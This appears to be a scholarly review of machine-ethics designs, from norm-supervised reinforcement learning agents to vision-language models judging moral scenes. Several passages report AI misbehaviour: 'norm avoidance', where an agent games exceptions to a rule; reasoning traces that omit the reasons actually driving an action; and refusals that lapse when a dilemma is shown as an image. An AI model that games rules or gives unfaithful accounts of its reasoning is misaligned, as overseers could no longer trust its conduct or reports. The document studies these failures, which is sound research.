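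Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, report that tests on humanoid robots showed such designs could make decisions safer and more transparent. They add that other researchers have applied formal verification to these designs, but object that the designs mostly rely on deterministic rules, which adapt poorly to uncertain surroundings. Simulation adds another source of error, because the system applies its rules to wrong predictions as if they were facts about the future.

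### From a state to a set of statements

Much later work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers describe the agent's world as a set of states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state. To add moral facts, they attach a *labelling function* L, which gives the statements that are true in each state. If AP is the list of basic statements, then

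L: S → 2^AP,

which means that L assigns to each state in S some subset of AP.

L does the job of the feature extractor f, but its input is the state of the world rather than sensor data. A simulator stores this state, so L can be a few lines of code, but a robot has to estimate the state. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that designers usually assume the labels are already in place, but that a system can also compute them from its observations when it enters a state.

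Rules can also connect one statement to another. Alcaraz uses *constitutive norms*, an idea from the philosopher John Searle, to specify what counts as what in a given context. For example, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person manages the shop. A hospital could specify that lying still on the floor and not answering counts as needing help. The detectors then only have to report visible facts, and staff can read and revise the step from those facts to the moral feature. Dancy's worry that the list of exceptions has no end still applies.

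### Supervising an agent that learns

Emery Neufeld and colleagues use labels in a *normative supervisor*, which works alongside a reinforcement learning agent. The supervisor's rules are written in a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions that allows exceptions, and a theorem prover filters out actions that break the rules. One of their tests is a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat the ghosts.

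In a later design by Neufeld, the rules also shape what the agent learns. Each time the agent acts, the system counts the violations and returns this count separately from the reward. The agent learns two estimates for every action, its expected reward and its expected violations. It then discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit and takes the most rewarding of the rest. Suppose the limit is 0.1:

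| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 0.90 | 10 |
| Take a detour | 0.05 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 2 |

The agent takes the detour. If every action exceeded the limit, it would keep only those with the fewest expected violations. The norms remain logical rules, but the agent can account for uncertainty about the outcomes of its actions. It still treats the present as certain, because each label is either true or false.

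Alcaraz extends this design with a debate about whether each norm applies. Software models of stakeholders, such as the system's user, its manufacturer and the legal authorities, contribute arguments based on the current facts. Some arguments attack others, and the system accepts an argument if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. For example, a hospital might forbid robots to stop in a corridor. "A person here needs help" attacks the argument that the prohibition applies, and "a nurse is already helping" attacks that argument. If only the first attack is available, the prohibition does not apply. If both are available, the second defeats the first and the prohibition applies. The system uses the result to tell the learning agent whether it has violated a norm. A separate program learns exceptions from records of behaviour.

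The thesis criticises the three systems it combines. Jiminy supplies the debate between stakeholders, but it needs many hand-written rules and heavy computation, and it cannot handle uncertainty. AJAR, Alcaraz's earlier framework, turns moral judgements into rewards, so an agent can trade a violation for better performance. Neufeld's agent needs an expert to fix its norms and limits in advance.

Neufeld's agent is also prone to what Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent exploits the exceptions to a norm. Suppose a delivery robot may use the staff lift only when it carries urgent medicine. It could learn to collect urgent medicine just to use the lift, without breaking the rule. This is a risk for any layer of statements that the agent's actions can make true.

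Alcaraz tests the main system on simulated taxis, with norms against speeding and against stopping on the road, and compares two versions of the agent by their reward and violations. The remedies for norm avoidance are tested in small artificial worlds. These differ in whether the agent or something else triggers the exception, whether a fully compliant route exists, and whether the agent has a legitimate second goal that triggers the exception anyway. The last difference matters because a remedy should not punish a robot that really has urgent medicine to deliver.

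### Two duties at a bridge

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds an agent that learns its rules from corrections. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about, and some fall into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them in. The labelling function provides two statements, B for "a person is on the bridge" and D for "a person is in the water". Each supports a duty:

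- δ₁: B → C, where C is the duty not to push anyone off the bridge
- δ₂: D → R, where R is the duty to rescue people in the water as quickly as possible

These are *default rules*, which allow a conclusion unless something stands in its way. The philosopher John Horty developed a logic that uses such rules to represent reasons. Let W be the known facts and S a set of rules that the agent might accept. A rule is *binding* given S if it passes three tests:

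- It is triggered, meaning that its premise follows from W and the conclusions of the rules in S.
- It is not conflicted, meaning that W and those conclusions do not contradict its own conclusion.
- It is not defeated, meaning that no triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that, given W, rules its own conclusion out.

The agent may act on a set of rules S if S contains exactly the rules that are binding given S. Horty calls such a set a *proper scenario*.

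Often the agent can respect both duties, and the set containing both rules is proper. The hard case arises when the quickest way to someone in the water leads straight into a person on the bridge. The agent detects this by comparing actions. Its rescue policy selects one step, "down", while the duty not to push allows every step except "down". Since no action satisfies both duties, the agent adds "not both C and R" to W. The logic then gives these results:

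| Rules accepted (S) | Binding if neither rule has priority | Binding if δ₂ has priority |
|---|---|---|
| None | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ | δ₁ | None |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | None | None |

A set of accepted rules is proper if it matches the rules that bind. Without a priority, the agent can act on either rule alone, and it picks one at random. Once δ₂ has priority, only the set containing δ₂ is proper, so the agent goes to the rescue.

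The agent starts with no rules or priorities. After each action, a *moral judge* can respond with a duty the agent should have followed and the fact that supports it. If the agent ignores someone in the water, the judge returns the duty R and the fact D. The agent then adds the rule D → R and ranks it above the rules it has just acted on. Dargasz intends people to play the judge eventually, but in the experiments the judge is a program that always puts rescue first.

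Duty C is a constraint, so the agent continues its delivery while a filter removes dangerous steps. Duty R is a goal, so a separate network trained to rescue people takes control. Neufeld's supervisor enforces only constraints, so it cannot enforce a duty to eventually help a person who cannot climb out of the water but is not drowning. No finite delay violates that duty, so the filter has no step to block.

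### What happened in the bridge world

Dargasz trained the agent on a grid of 49 squares and compared it with an agent trained by *multi-objective learning*. The second agent had no rules and instead received rewards for deliveries and rescues and a penalty for pushing people. A method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculated how heavily to weight the moral rewards so that the best policy always put them first. Each agent ran for 1,000 test episodes.

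| | Reason-based agent | Multi-objective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents rescued people whenever anyone was in the water. The reason-based agent pushed someone in exactly the 44 cases in which it detected a conflict, as its priority required. The multi-objective agent had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where one of the walkers always fell in, and went there to wait. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before the fall, so it made fewer rescues.

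Dargasz argues that the multi-objective agent overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training world that would not hold elsewhere. This is convincing for the place where the walker falls, but less so for the decision to wait. The time a person has left is morally relevant in any world, and the reason-based agent has no statement about it.

A second experiment shows the cost of this gap. The agent started every episode in the conflict, a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in, and someone in the water could drown at each step. Over 1,000 episodes per setting, the results were:

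| Chance of drowning per step | Successful rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

At the highest risk, the agent pushed more people into the water than it rescued. Its behaviour did not change between the settings, because B and D were true in all of them. Dargasz defends this as robustness, since a shift from 10% to 11% should not suddenly reverse a moral decision. Dargasz also argues that putting rescue first is reasonable for a judge who does not know the probabilities. But if waiting one step would clear the bridge, then at a 10% risk it would reduce the rescue rate only from 76% to roughly 68% and would spare the person on the bridge. Many people would accept that trade-off, but the agent cannot represent it.

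Even when its rules are correct, an action filter can make a planner useless if the planner has never learned to work with it. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the filter, in a world where a stationary person blocked one of two bridges. The network learned the shorter route, which crossed the blocked bridge. With the filter switched on, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered none of 1,000 packages. After training with the filter on, it used the other bridge and delivered them all without pushing anyone.

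Dargasz then moved the stationary person to the other bridge. The agent pushed people 438 times in 1,000 episodes and detected no conflict, because the network that predicts collisions had not been trained on examples of anyone standing there. The agent still had the statement "a person is on the bridge" and the duty not to push. The error occurred in the step from the duty to the list of safe actions, so someone reading the rules would not see it.

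Retraining only the collision network stopped the pushing but reduced deliveries to 586. Retraining the delivery network too restored full performance. The multi-objective agent also failed in the changed world, with 477 deliveries and 195 pushes, and had to learn everything again. Separate networks did help when people began falling in at a different place, because Dargasz only had to replace the rescue network. On a larger grid with three bridges, the reason-based agent made 568 rescues in 577 episodes with someone in the water, while calculating the weights for the multi-objective agent exceeded a two-hour limit.

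### Letting the priority depend on the facts

Dargasz says a main limitation is that the agent does not consider expected outcomes, and suggests two remedies. One is to split the duty to rescue in two. "Rescue the person before they drown" could rank highest, followed by "do not push anyone" and then "rescue as quickly as possible". An agent with time to spare would then wait at the bridge, but would still hurry when nobody was in its way.

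The other remedy uses a version of Horty's logic in which rules can set priorities. Let τ be a threshold for a good enough prospect of rescue. The new rules are:

- If some action that pushes nobody leaves the prospect of rescue above τ, then δ₁ outranks δ₂.
- Otherwise, δ₂ outranks δ₁.

The thesis explains the rules this way, but the two rankings are reversed in its formulas. The threshold appears in a rule that anyone can read, not hidden in a network. Dargasz still calls it an "ethical hyper-parameter" and argues that the judge, not the programmer, should set it.

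The quantity the threshold applies to matters as much as the threshold's value. If τ is a 50% chance of rescue, the agent waits when the drowning risk is 10%, because waiting leaves a chance of about 68%. When the risk is 30%, waiting would leave a chance of only about 29%, so the agent goes ahead and risks pushing someone, even though this raises the chance of rescue by only about 12 percentage points, to 41%. A better rule would compare how much waiting reduces the chance of rescue with the risk that pushing poses to the person on the bridge. This would be similar to how numerical systems weigh expected harms.

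### Facts without a symbol

The judge can correct the agent's rules but cannot add labels to its vocabulary. In Dargasz's definition, the judge can cite only a label that holds in the current state. Suppose the person on the bridge is sometimes a small child, and the judge thinks the agent should hold back when that happens. The labels contain only B, so the judge cannot give the child's age as the reason.

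If the judge still corrects the agent, first in favour of rescue and later in favour of not pushing, the published algorithm adds the second priority without removing the first. Each rule then defeats the other. By Horty's tests, the only proper scenario is the empty set, so the agent has no duty to either person and continues with its delivery. The Andersons' program, GenEth, handles this better because it detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to add a feature.

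General categories reduce the problem. Dargasz proposes a rule about rescuing living beings, with more specific rules for people and animals that can have different priorities. The agent would then have a duty to rescue a drowning dog even if nobody had written a rule about dogs, as long as the labelling function labelled it a living being. Someone still has to anticipate distinctions that cut across these categories, such as whether the person on the bridge can swim.

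### Rules with probabilities and ranks

A system with logical rules does not have to treat every statement as certain. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a hospital robot that serves three patients. It knows its position, its battery level and who has called, but not what each patient wants, which could be a glass of water or resuscitation. The robot instead has a probability for each possibility. If θ stands for what it knows and ω for a complete description of the situation, the probability of ω is the product of the probabilities of the unknown facts:

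P(ω | θ) = ∏ P(ωᵢ | θ).

The product assumes that the unknown facts are independent once θ is fixed, but in the corridor they often are not. For example, being unconscious and having trouble breathing tend to occur together. If the person has a 20% chance of each, the product gives a 4% chance of both, but the true figure could be as high as 20%.

Baum and colleagues reject maximising expected utility as the robot's only ethical principle. Suppose the robot has enough charge to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to reach the charging station afterwards. If other patients will probably need resuscitation later, leaving to recharge can have the higher expected utility. They argue that at least some ethicists would want the robot to stay, and that nobody would trust a robot seen turning away from a dying patient. They therefore add explicit principles, grouped in ranked classes.

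These principles apply to the facts, whether or not the robot knows them. A robot that has only probabilities also needs a rule for when to act on them, and that rule is hard to choose when duties are strictly ranked. If any chance of breaking a higher duty outweighs a certain breach of a lower one, the robot will always delay urgent medicine over a one-in-a-million chance that a dozing visitor is dying.

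Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, express a ranking as weights, which can soften it. Their benchmark contains 98 simulated dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. The lowest-ranked norm has weight 1, and each higher norm has the weight

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference that should count. With two norms and β = 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1. A one-point change in the probability of breaking the higher norm then outweighs anything the lower norm can contribute, but a change of less than half a point may not.

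In one dilemma, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one person in front of it and save the rest. One norm forbids harming someone by pushing them and the other forbids deaths, measured as a share of five. The formula gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Action | Score if not pushing ranks first | Score if preventing deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|
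| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In the first column, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002. The actions are ranked as intended, but anyone who looks only at the overall score would think that an agent that does nothing behaves almost perfectly. Rosen and colleagues also calculate a separate score for each norm, which makes the difference visible.

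### Where the statements come from

The agents in all of these bridge and trolley experiments start with correct statements. Dargasz's simulator contains the labelling function, so the agent never mistakes a log for a person in the water. In *MoralityGym*, the simulator reports whether each character is a human, an animal or a robot, whether it has been harmed, and which norms each step has triggered. Briggs's objection that designers supply the description ready-made applies to both.

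The governor that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut built for robot arms might seem to fill this gap, because it combines a neural network with a rule. The network is a small language model trained on the ETHICS dataset, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a written description of the arm's task and estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates

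risk = 0.6p + 0.2 × (1 − the larger of p and 1 − p) + 0.2 × (the variance of p and 1 − p).

If the risk reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

With only two classes, the second and third terms, which are meant to account for uncertainty, depend entirely on p. The second is largest when the model is unsure and the third when it is sure, but the total risk always rises with p. Any threshold on the risk is therefore equivalent to some threshold on p, so the extra terms add no information to the decision.

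The model classified 2,039 of 2,782 descriptions correctly (73%). It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable descriptions (33%) and wrongly blocked 22% of the acceptable ones. A conservative safety filter would err by blocking too much, so these results don't support the study's description of them as consistent with one. During training, the model's error on new examples roughly tripled while its error on the training examples fell close to zero, a clear sign that it was memorising them.

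The study uses no real perception. The robot-arm tests use written task descriptions that vary in danger and closeness to people, so the text already specifies how close people are. If a child walked up to the arm after the description was written, the governor's verdict would not change. The study presents the governor as an addition to ordinary sensor-based safety controls, which would have to detect the child.

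It makes sense to test reasoning on correct statements first, because if an agent then fails in Dargasz's bridge world, the fault must lie in the rules or in the networks that carry them out, not in the labels. But we can infer little from the results about how the same rules would perform with a detector that sometimes misses a person in the water. Under Dargasz's design, one missed detection would end the duty to rescue and return control to the delivery network. Researchers could measure the effect of such errors without building a robot, by corrupting the simulator's labels at the error rates of real detectors and counting how many more people drown.

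## Moral features learned from images or written in words

Dargasz's agent could not learn to hold back for a child on the bridge, because its list of labels did not include age. Designers can avoid writing such a list by training a neural network on examples of moral judgement and using the numbers it computes as the moral feature layer. They can also have a vision-language model describe the scene in ordinary sentences, which can mention a child even if the designers never planned for one.

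### Predicting how people rate a photograph

Much of the work on learned moral features uses the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 photographs that more than 2,000 people rated. Each photograph has a score from 1 (blameworthy) to 5 (praiseworthy) and further scores for how closely it relates to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, these five concerns underlie people's moral intuitions.

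Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, tested how well a computer can predict these scores. They used CLIP, a model that converts an image or a sentence into a list of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so that an image and a sentence that match get similar lists. If x is the list for a photograph and y is its average human score, the prediction is w · x. The weights w are those that minimise

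Σ (y − w · x)² + α‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the training photographs. Zhu and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the photographs and tested them on the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in human scores that the predictions account for, averaged over the six scores.

| Input | R² |
|---|---|
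| Separate words of a caption | 0.38 |
| Whole caption | 0.43 |
| Greyscale image | 0.59 |
| Colour image | 0.63 |
| Colour image and caption | 0.63 |

The captions came from Microsoft's captioning software and, by this measure, lost almost a third of what the images revealed about people's moral reactions. This is a reason for caution about using captions as the layer between perception and action. However, these captions were general-purpose, and software instructed to look for people in danger might lose less.

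Removing colour lowered accuracy for all six scores, so the predictions depend partly on colour. Colour can reveal blood or fire, but it can also reflect lighting, which is irrelevant to whether somebody needs help.

Much of what such networks learn may be which objects are present. In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort the same photographs into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of the five concerns. It was right 27.4% of the time, while a simpler classifier given only the probabilities of 1,000 kinds of object was right 23.6% of the time. The small gap matters because object labels alone would not reveal the danger in Greenberg's kettle example, which depends on where the toddler is. The network was a modified version of AlexNet, a 2012 design, so a modern one would probably do better.

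### Arranging images by moral theme

Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, changed CLIP itself, so that images and texts with the same moral labels get similar lists of numbers. If A is the set of moral labels on an image and B the set on a text, their moral similarity is

s(A, B) = 2 |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| − 1.

This is 1 if the labels are identical and −1 if they have none in common. An image labelled "care" and "loyalty" and a text labelled only "care" have a similarity of 0. Training then minimises

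(1 − λ) L_CLIP + λ L_moral,

where L_CLIP is CLIP's original objective and L_moral is the average squared difference between s and the similarity of the two lists of numbers. The best version used λ = 0.4.

Condez and colleagues tested MoralCLIP as an image search engine. Given a photograph, the system ranks the others by similarity. Mean average precision, which is high when the top-ranked images share a moral label with the query, was 42% for the original CLIP and 72% for MoralCLIP. For a black-and-white picture of a handshake, CLIP returned other black-and-white pictures, while MoralCLIP returned a person with a dog, people working together, two people talking and a thoughtful soldier.

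The training labels are weaker than the search results suggest. People had rated only 2,401 of the 15,000 training images, and a classifier trained on those ratings labelled the other 84%. Condez and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with the majority view of human annotators on a sample of 200 images. Agreement was 0.45 for care and 0.02 for authority, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their conclusion that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns seems fair for care, but the authority score provides no evidence for it. The annotators also disagreed considerably with one another, so part of the problem lies in the categories.

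### Why a rating is not a moral feature

Even if perfectly predicted, these ratings would be a poor substitute for the entries a principle needs, because the rating r(x) depends on the image and not on what the robot does next. In the corridor, driving on, taking a detour and calling staff all start from the same image, so they get the same rating, and the robot cannot use it to choose between them.

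A rating is also already a moral judgement, so a network that outputs "praiseworthy, 4.2" has moved some of the judging from the decision rule π into the feature extractor f, where a hospital cannot easily read or change it. Applying the principle of aid requires knowing whether the person needs help and whether anyone is giving it, and a score of 4.2 provides neither fact. The handshake search has the same limitation, because a system that treats a handshake and a man with his dog as similar has found a shared theme but discarded facts such as who agreed to what.

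Averaging also hides disagreement. A score of 3 can mean that everyone found a picture neutral, or that half the raters found it blameworthy and half found it praiseworthy. Condez and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings erases cultural differences.

A robot could still use learned ratings to decide which scenes to analyze more closely. Rating each frame would take little computation, and the robot could run a slower analysis whenever a rating suggests that people would find the scene morally charged. Zhu and colleagues use their model in a similar way, to look for patterns across hundreds of thousands of news photographs that nobody has rated.

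### Descriptions in ordinary language

A written description can include relations ("the kettle is within the toddler's reach") and doubts ("she may be asleep"). A language model can apply principles to it directly, and staff can read it. But a description has to leave out most of the facts in a scene, and some captioning software leaves out important ones. Google's software refused to caption some of the sensitive photographs in the moral image database, and Condez and colleagues had to look for a captioning model that would describe harmful scenes without sanitising them.

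In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what different kinds of text add to an image. They built 550 simulated scenes from eleven types of everyday task. Each scene has an ordinary goal and an unstated social norm, and the robot can reach the goal with or without breaking the norm. In one task, a friend asks the robot to find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. A vision-language model receives an image of the scene from the robot's position and plans a sequence of actions. The score depends only on those actions, not on anything the model writes about being polite.

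Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. Without any hint about norms, the three models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. A broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules" raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

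Some failures may have occurred because the planners followed their instructions literally. In one task, a hungry robot has to eat the bread on the table, and the norm requires it to wash the dish afterwards. No planner included this step without a hint. A plan for eating bread can reasonably end when the bread is gone, and a person would often wash up later. The private bedroom is a clearer case because the violation happens on the way to the goal. The planners respected the room's privacy in 0.7% of trials without a hint and in 71.3% when given the rule.

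To find out which information the planners lacked, Zhao and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and changed only the text accompanying the image.

| Text added to the goal | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint generated from the image | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
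| Human description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the facts worked almost as well as stating the rule, while general norms hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues infer that the planner errs mainly because it fails to identify which visible facts matter, and less because it lacks the norms. The result fits Blum's example of the subway passengers, who differ in what they notice.

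However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each task tested. For a scene with a queue, they wrote that several people were standing in an ordered line, and left out the colour of the walls. They had already selected the facts that matter, which is the hardest part of the layer's job. The bedroom description even includes the instruction to "consider whether you should enter although the bedroom door is open", which nearly states the rule. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can use well-chosen facts, but not that a machine can choose them. A useful control would be an equally long description of facts that don't matter.

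The comparison with general norms is also harder to interpret than it seems. The software retrieved five norms from a collection of more than 150,000, but Zhao and colleagues did not check whether these applied to the scene. If they usually didn't, the planner may have ignored them for that reason.

The generated hints come closer to a real layer, because a small vision-language model wrote them from the image and the goal alone. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes. When the image was hidden from this model but not from the planner, the planner followed the norm in 36.7% of scenes and reached the goal in only 31.6%, so the hints drew on the image. The planner both reached the goal and followed the norm in 94% of scenes about giving way to someone, but in only 16% of those about private rooms. The hints proposed a norm as well as describing the scene, so these results don't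 isolate the effect of description.

The human descriptions lowered the share of scenes in which the planner reached its goal from 77.6% to 67.5%, and raised the share in which it followed the norm but failed at the task from 2.1% to 16.9%. Every scene had a solution that reached the goal and followed the norm. For example, a robot that gives up on asking for directions because it sees people talking respects the norm against interrupting, but overlooks the person nearby who is free.

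### The same dilemma as text, caption and image

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, provide some evidence that having a model describe an image in writing first can affect its moral decisions. They presented moral dilemmas in three ways. In text mode, the model read a short description. In image mode, it saw a video-game-style scene with the dilemma printed inside the picture. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out the printed text, then decided from that text alone.

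The six models tested were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Qwen3-VL in two sizes, LLaMA-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. All date from 2025 or earlier and have since been superseded.

The first experiment varied only how many people acting would save and how many it would sacrifice. In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 when this would sacrifice ten people to save one, and about 0.6 when it would sacrifice one to save ten. In image mode, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. LLaVA almost never acted in text mode and almost always acted in image mode, even when acting would sacrifice far more people than it saved. Results in caption mode were mostly similar to those in text mode. Gemini-2.5-flash was more consistent than most, and the larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one, so the effect may be weaker in today's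 models.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much less willing a model was to act when the harm was a means to the goal rather than a side effect, the distinction that Mikhail's act trees represent. For LLaMA, the effect on the log odds of acting was −0.42 in text mode, −0.24 in caption mode and +0.06 in image mode, so its reluctance to use people as a means was weaker with captions than with text and absent with images.

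These results favour a written layer, but the printed text limits what they show about robots. The pictures already gave the numbers of people and the available choices in words, which the models copied out with more than 95% accuracy. A camera in a hospital corridor would record a scene without such text. The experiment shows that a model can respond differently to the same words depending on whether it reads them as text or in a picture, but not that its captions would pick out the relevant facts of an unlabelled scene.

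Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to images triggering something like humans' fast, intuitive thinking. They also offer a simpler explanation, that developers have done most of their safety training on text. This second explanation fits the finding that Gemini-2.5-flash often refused to answer in text and caption modes but almost never in image mode.

In text mode, the models' answers favoured saving humans over animals, young people over old, women over men, poor people over rich and less educated people over well-educated. In image mode, almost all of these preferences fell towards zero, which Yang and colleagues describe as a collapse of social values. Losing the preference for humans over animals would worry most people. But many ethical codes require equal treatment of men and women, or of rich and poor, so the image-mode answers should not be judged by how well they match the text-mode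 preferences. Whether a system should have access to such attributes at all is a separate question.

Equal treatment is reassuring only if it comes from impartiality, however, and here it may come from insensitivity to everything in the scene. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues varied both the numbers of people and their characteristics in a trolley problem, then calculated how much each contributed to a model's decisions. For the smaller Qwen model, characteristics such as race, gender and profession accounted for 58% of the total in caption mode and 95% in image mode, while the contribution of numbers fell from about 22% to less than 5%. Because these are shares of a total, the share for characteristics can rise simply because the share for numbers falls. Even so, the results complicate both explanations and make it hard to call the model impartial.

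### Comparing actions in one scene

Vision-language models often do well when they only have to classify something as wrong or not. In *MORALISE*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired 2,481 real-world images with short texts and tested whether 19 models could tell if the behaviour was morally wrong. GPT-4o was right 87% of the time, and the best model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, almost 90%. Newer models have since replaced these.

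A robot has the harder task of comparing actions within one scene. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) matched 8,444 images with 21,977 possible actions. People rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and recorded whether their judgement depended on the text, the image or both. For example, accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky, but raters judged it neutral for a picture of someone overheated in a public place in daylight, with a concerned older adult. They judged it wrong to pressure someone to drink from an opened bottle, whatever the picture showed.

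Park and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. On a common measure of ranking quality, all six scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1. But when two actions belonged to the same image and their average ratings differed by at least one point, the models ordered them correctly only 53% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single human rater agreed with the other two about 72% of the time, so people did better than the models but still often disagreed.

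The first measure can give a high score to a wrong ranking. In its simplest version, putting two actions rated 4 and 2 in the wrong order still scores 0.86. A designer who saw only that score could conclude that a model was ready to choose between a robot's options, even though its choices within a scene were little better than chance.

The models did worst on pairs in which people had judged one action from the image alone and the other from the image and text together. To order these pairs correctly, a model has to distinguish visible facts that determine the judgment from those that only change what the action means.

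### Rules in plain language

In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed this obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a language model a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language that it reads before every decision.

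Their constitution works as an action filter. The model receives the rules, an image, a description of the robot's situation and a proposed instruction, and checks whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, the robot is a chef and the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, since superseded, flagged this as a violation, gave the fire hazard as the reason, cited the rule about identifying hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

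Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used AI models to write the rules. One model takes an ordinary photograph of a home or office and proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator makes the change, and the first model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would exclude the bad ones. Another process looks for cases that a rule handles badly and amends the rule. Amending one constitution, or set of rules, raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3% on ASIMOV, a benchmark the researchers built from these scenes, hospital injury reports and written dilemmas. It did better than rules written by people and better than no rules.

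Sermanet and colleagues found that amending rules tended to make them more general, whereas Dancy's worry about endless exceptions would suggest that they grow longer and more specific. They also found a reason to keep some detail, since long constitutions hold up better against tampering with the model than short, general ones, which depend more on the model being well-intentioned.

A constitution supplies principles but not the facts they apply to. The rule about hazards helps only if the model recognises the hazard, and in the stove example the instruction mentions the lit stove. The model is also given a description of the situation, in which it is a chef with a waiting customer. Briggs criticised the same division of labour in earlier systems.

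*EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for testing only whether a model accepts or rejects instructions, which covers only part of safe behaviour. It also assesses whether the model identifies the risk and handles it in a workable way.

The second version of the benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), measured how much the models depended on having the facts in words. Its scenes drew on US hospital records, including one about a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all now superseded, each identified the likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios. In short videos, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude, with a smaller drop for Gemini. The written and filmed scenarios were not identical,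 so the gap may partly reflect harder cases in the videos. But written scenarios, like the descriptions in NormAct, also give a model relevant facts, such as the pill in the child's mouth, that it would have to detect for itself in a video.

Even with written scenarios, the models were worse at predicting how an action would change the risk, and the best was right 74% of the time. A robot needs these predictions to apply any comparative definition of harm.

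### Whether the written reasons guide the action

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a robot could do the same before it moves. This text, called a *reasoning trace*, seems to provide a moral feature layer that anyone can read, but it may omit some of the reasons for the robot's action. For example, a car's trace might contain the prediction that a pedestrian is about to cross and the conclusion that the car should slow down, while the car may also slow down for a reason missing from the trace.

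Write x for the image, t for the trace and P(a | x, t) for the probability that the system then takes action a. If replacing t with a different trace t′ never changes this probability, so that

P(a | x, t) = P(a | x, t′),

the text accompanies the action without influencing it. Engineers can test this by editing the trace and leaving the image alone.

*NormAct* includes something close to this test. Changing only the text that accompanied the image raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, so text can clearly influence what a planner does, but people wrote that text. The planners also wrote a brief explanation for each step, which Zhao and colleagues excluded from the score because a planner may describe a norm and then break it.

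Park and colleagues used an automated checker to classify whether the verdict in each model-written explanation depended on the text, the image or both. In 54% to 79% of the cases where people had relied on the image, alone or with the text, the verdict in the model's explanation did not depend on the image. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of this error, though it almost never invented visual details. The checker agreed with human annotators on only 71.5% of a sample.

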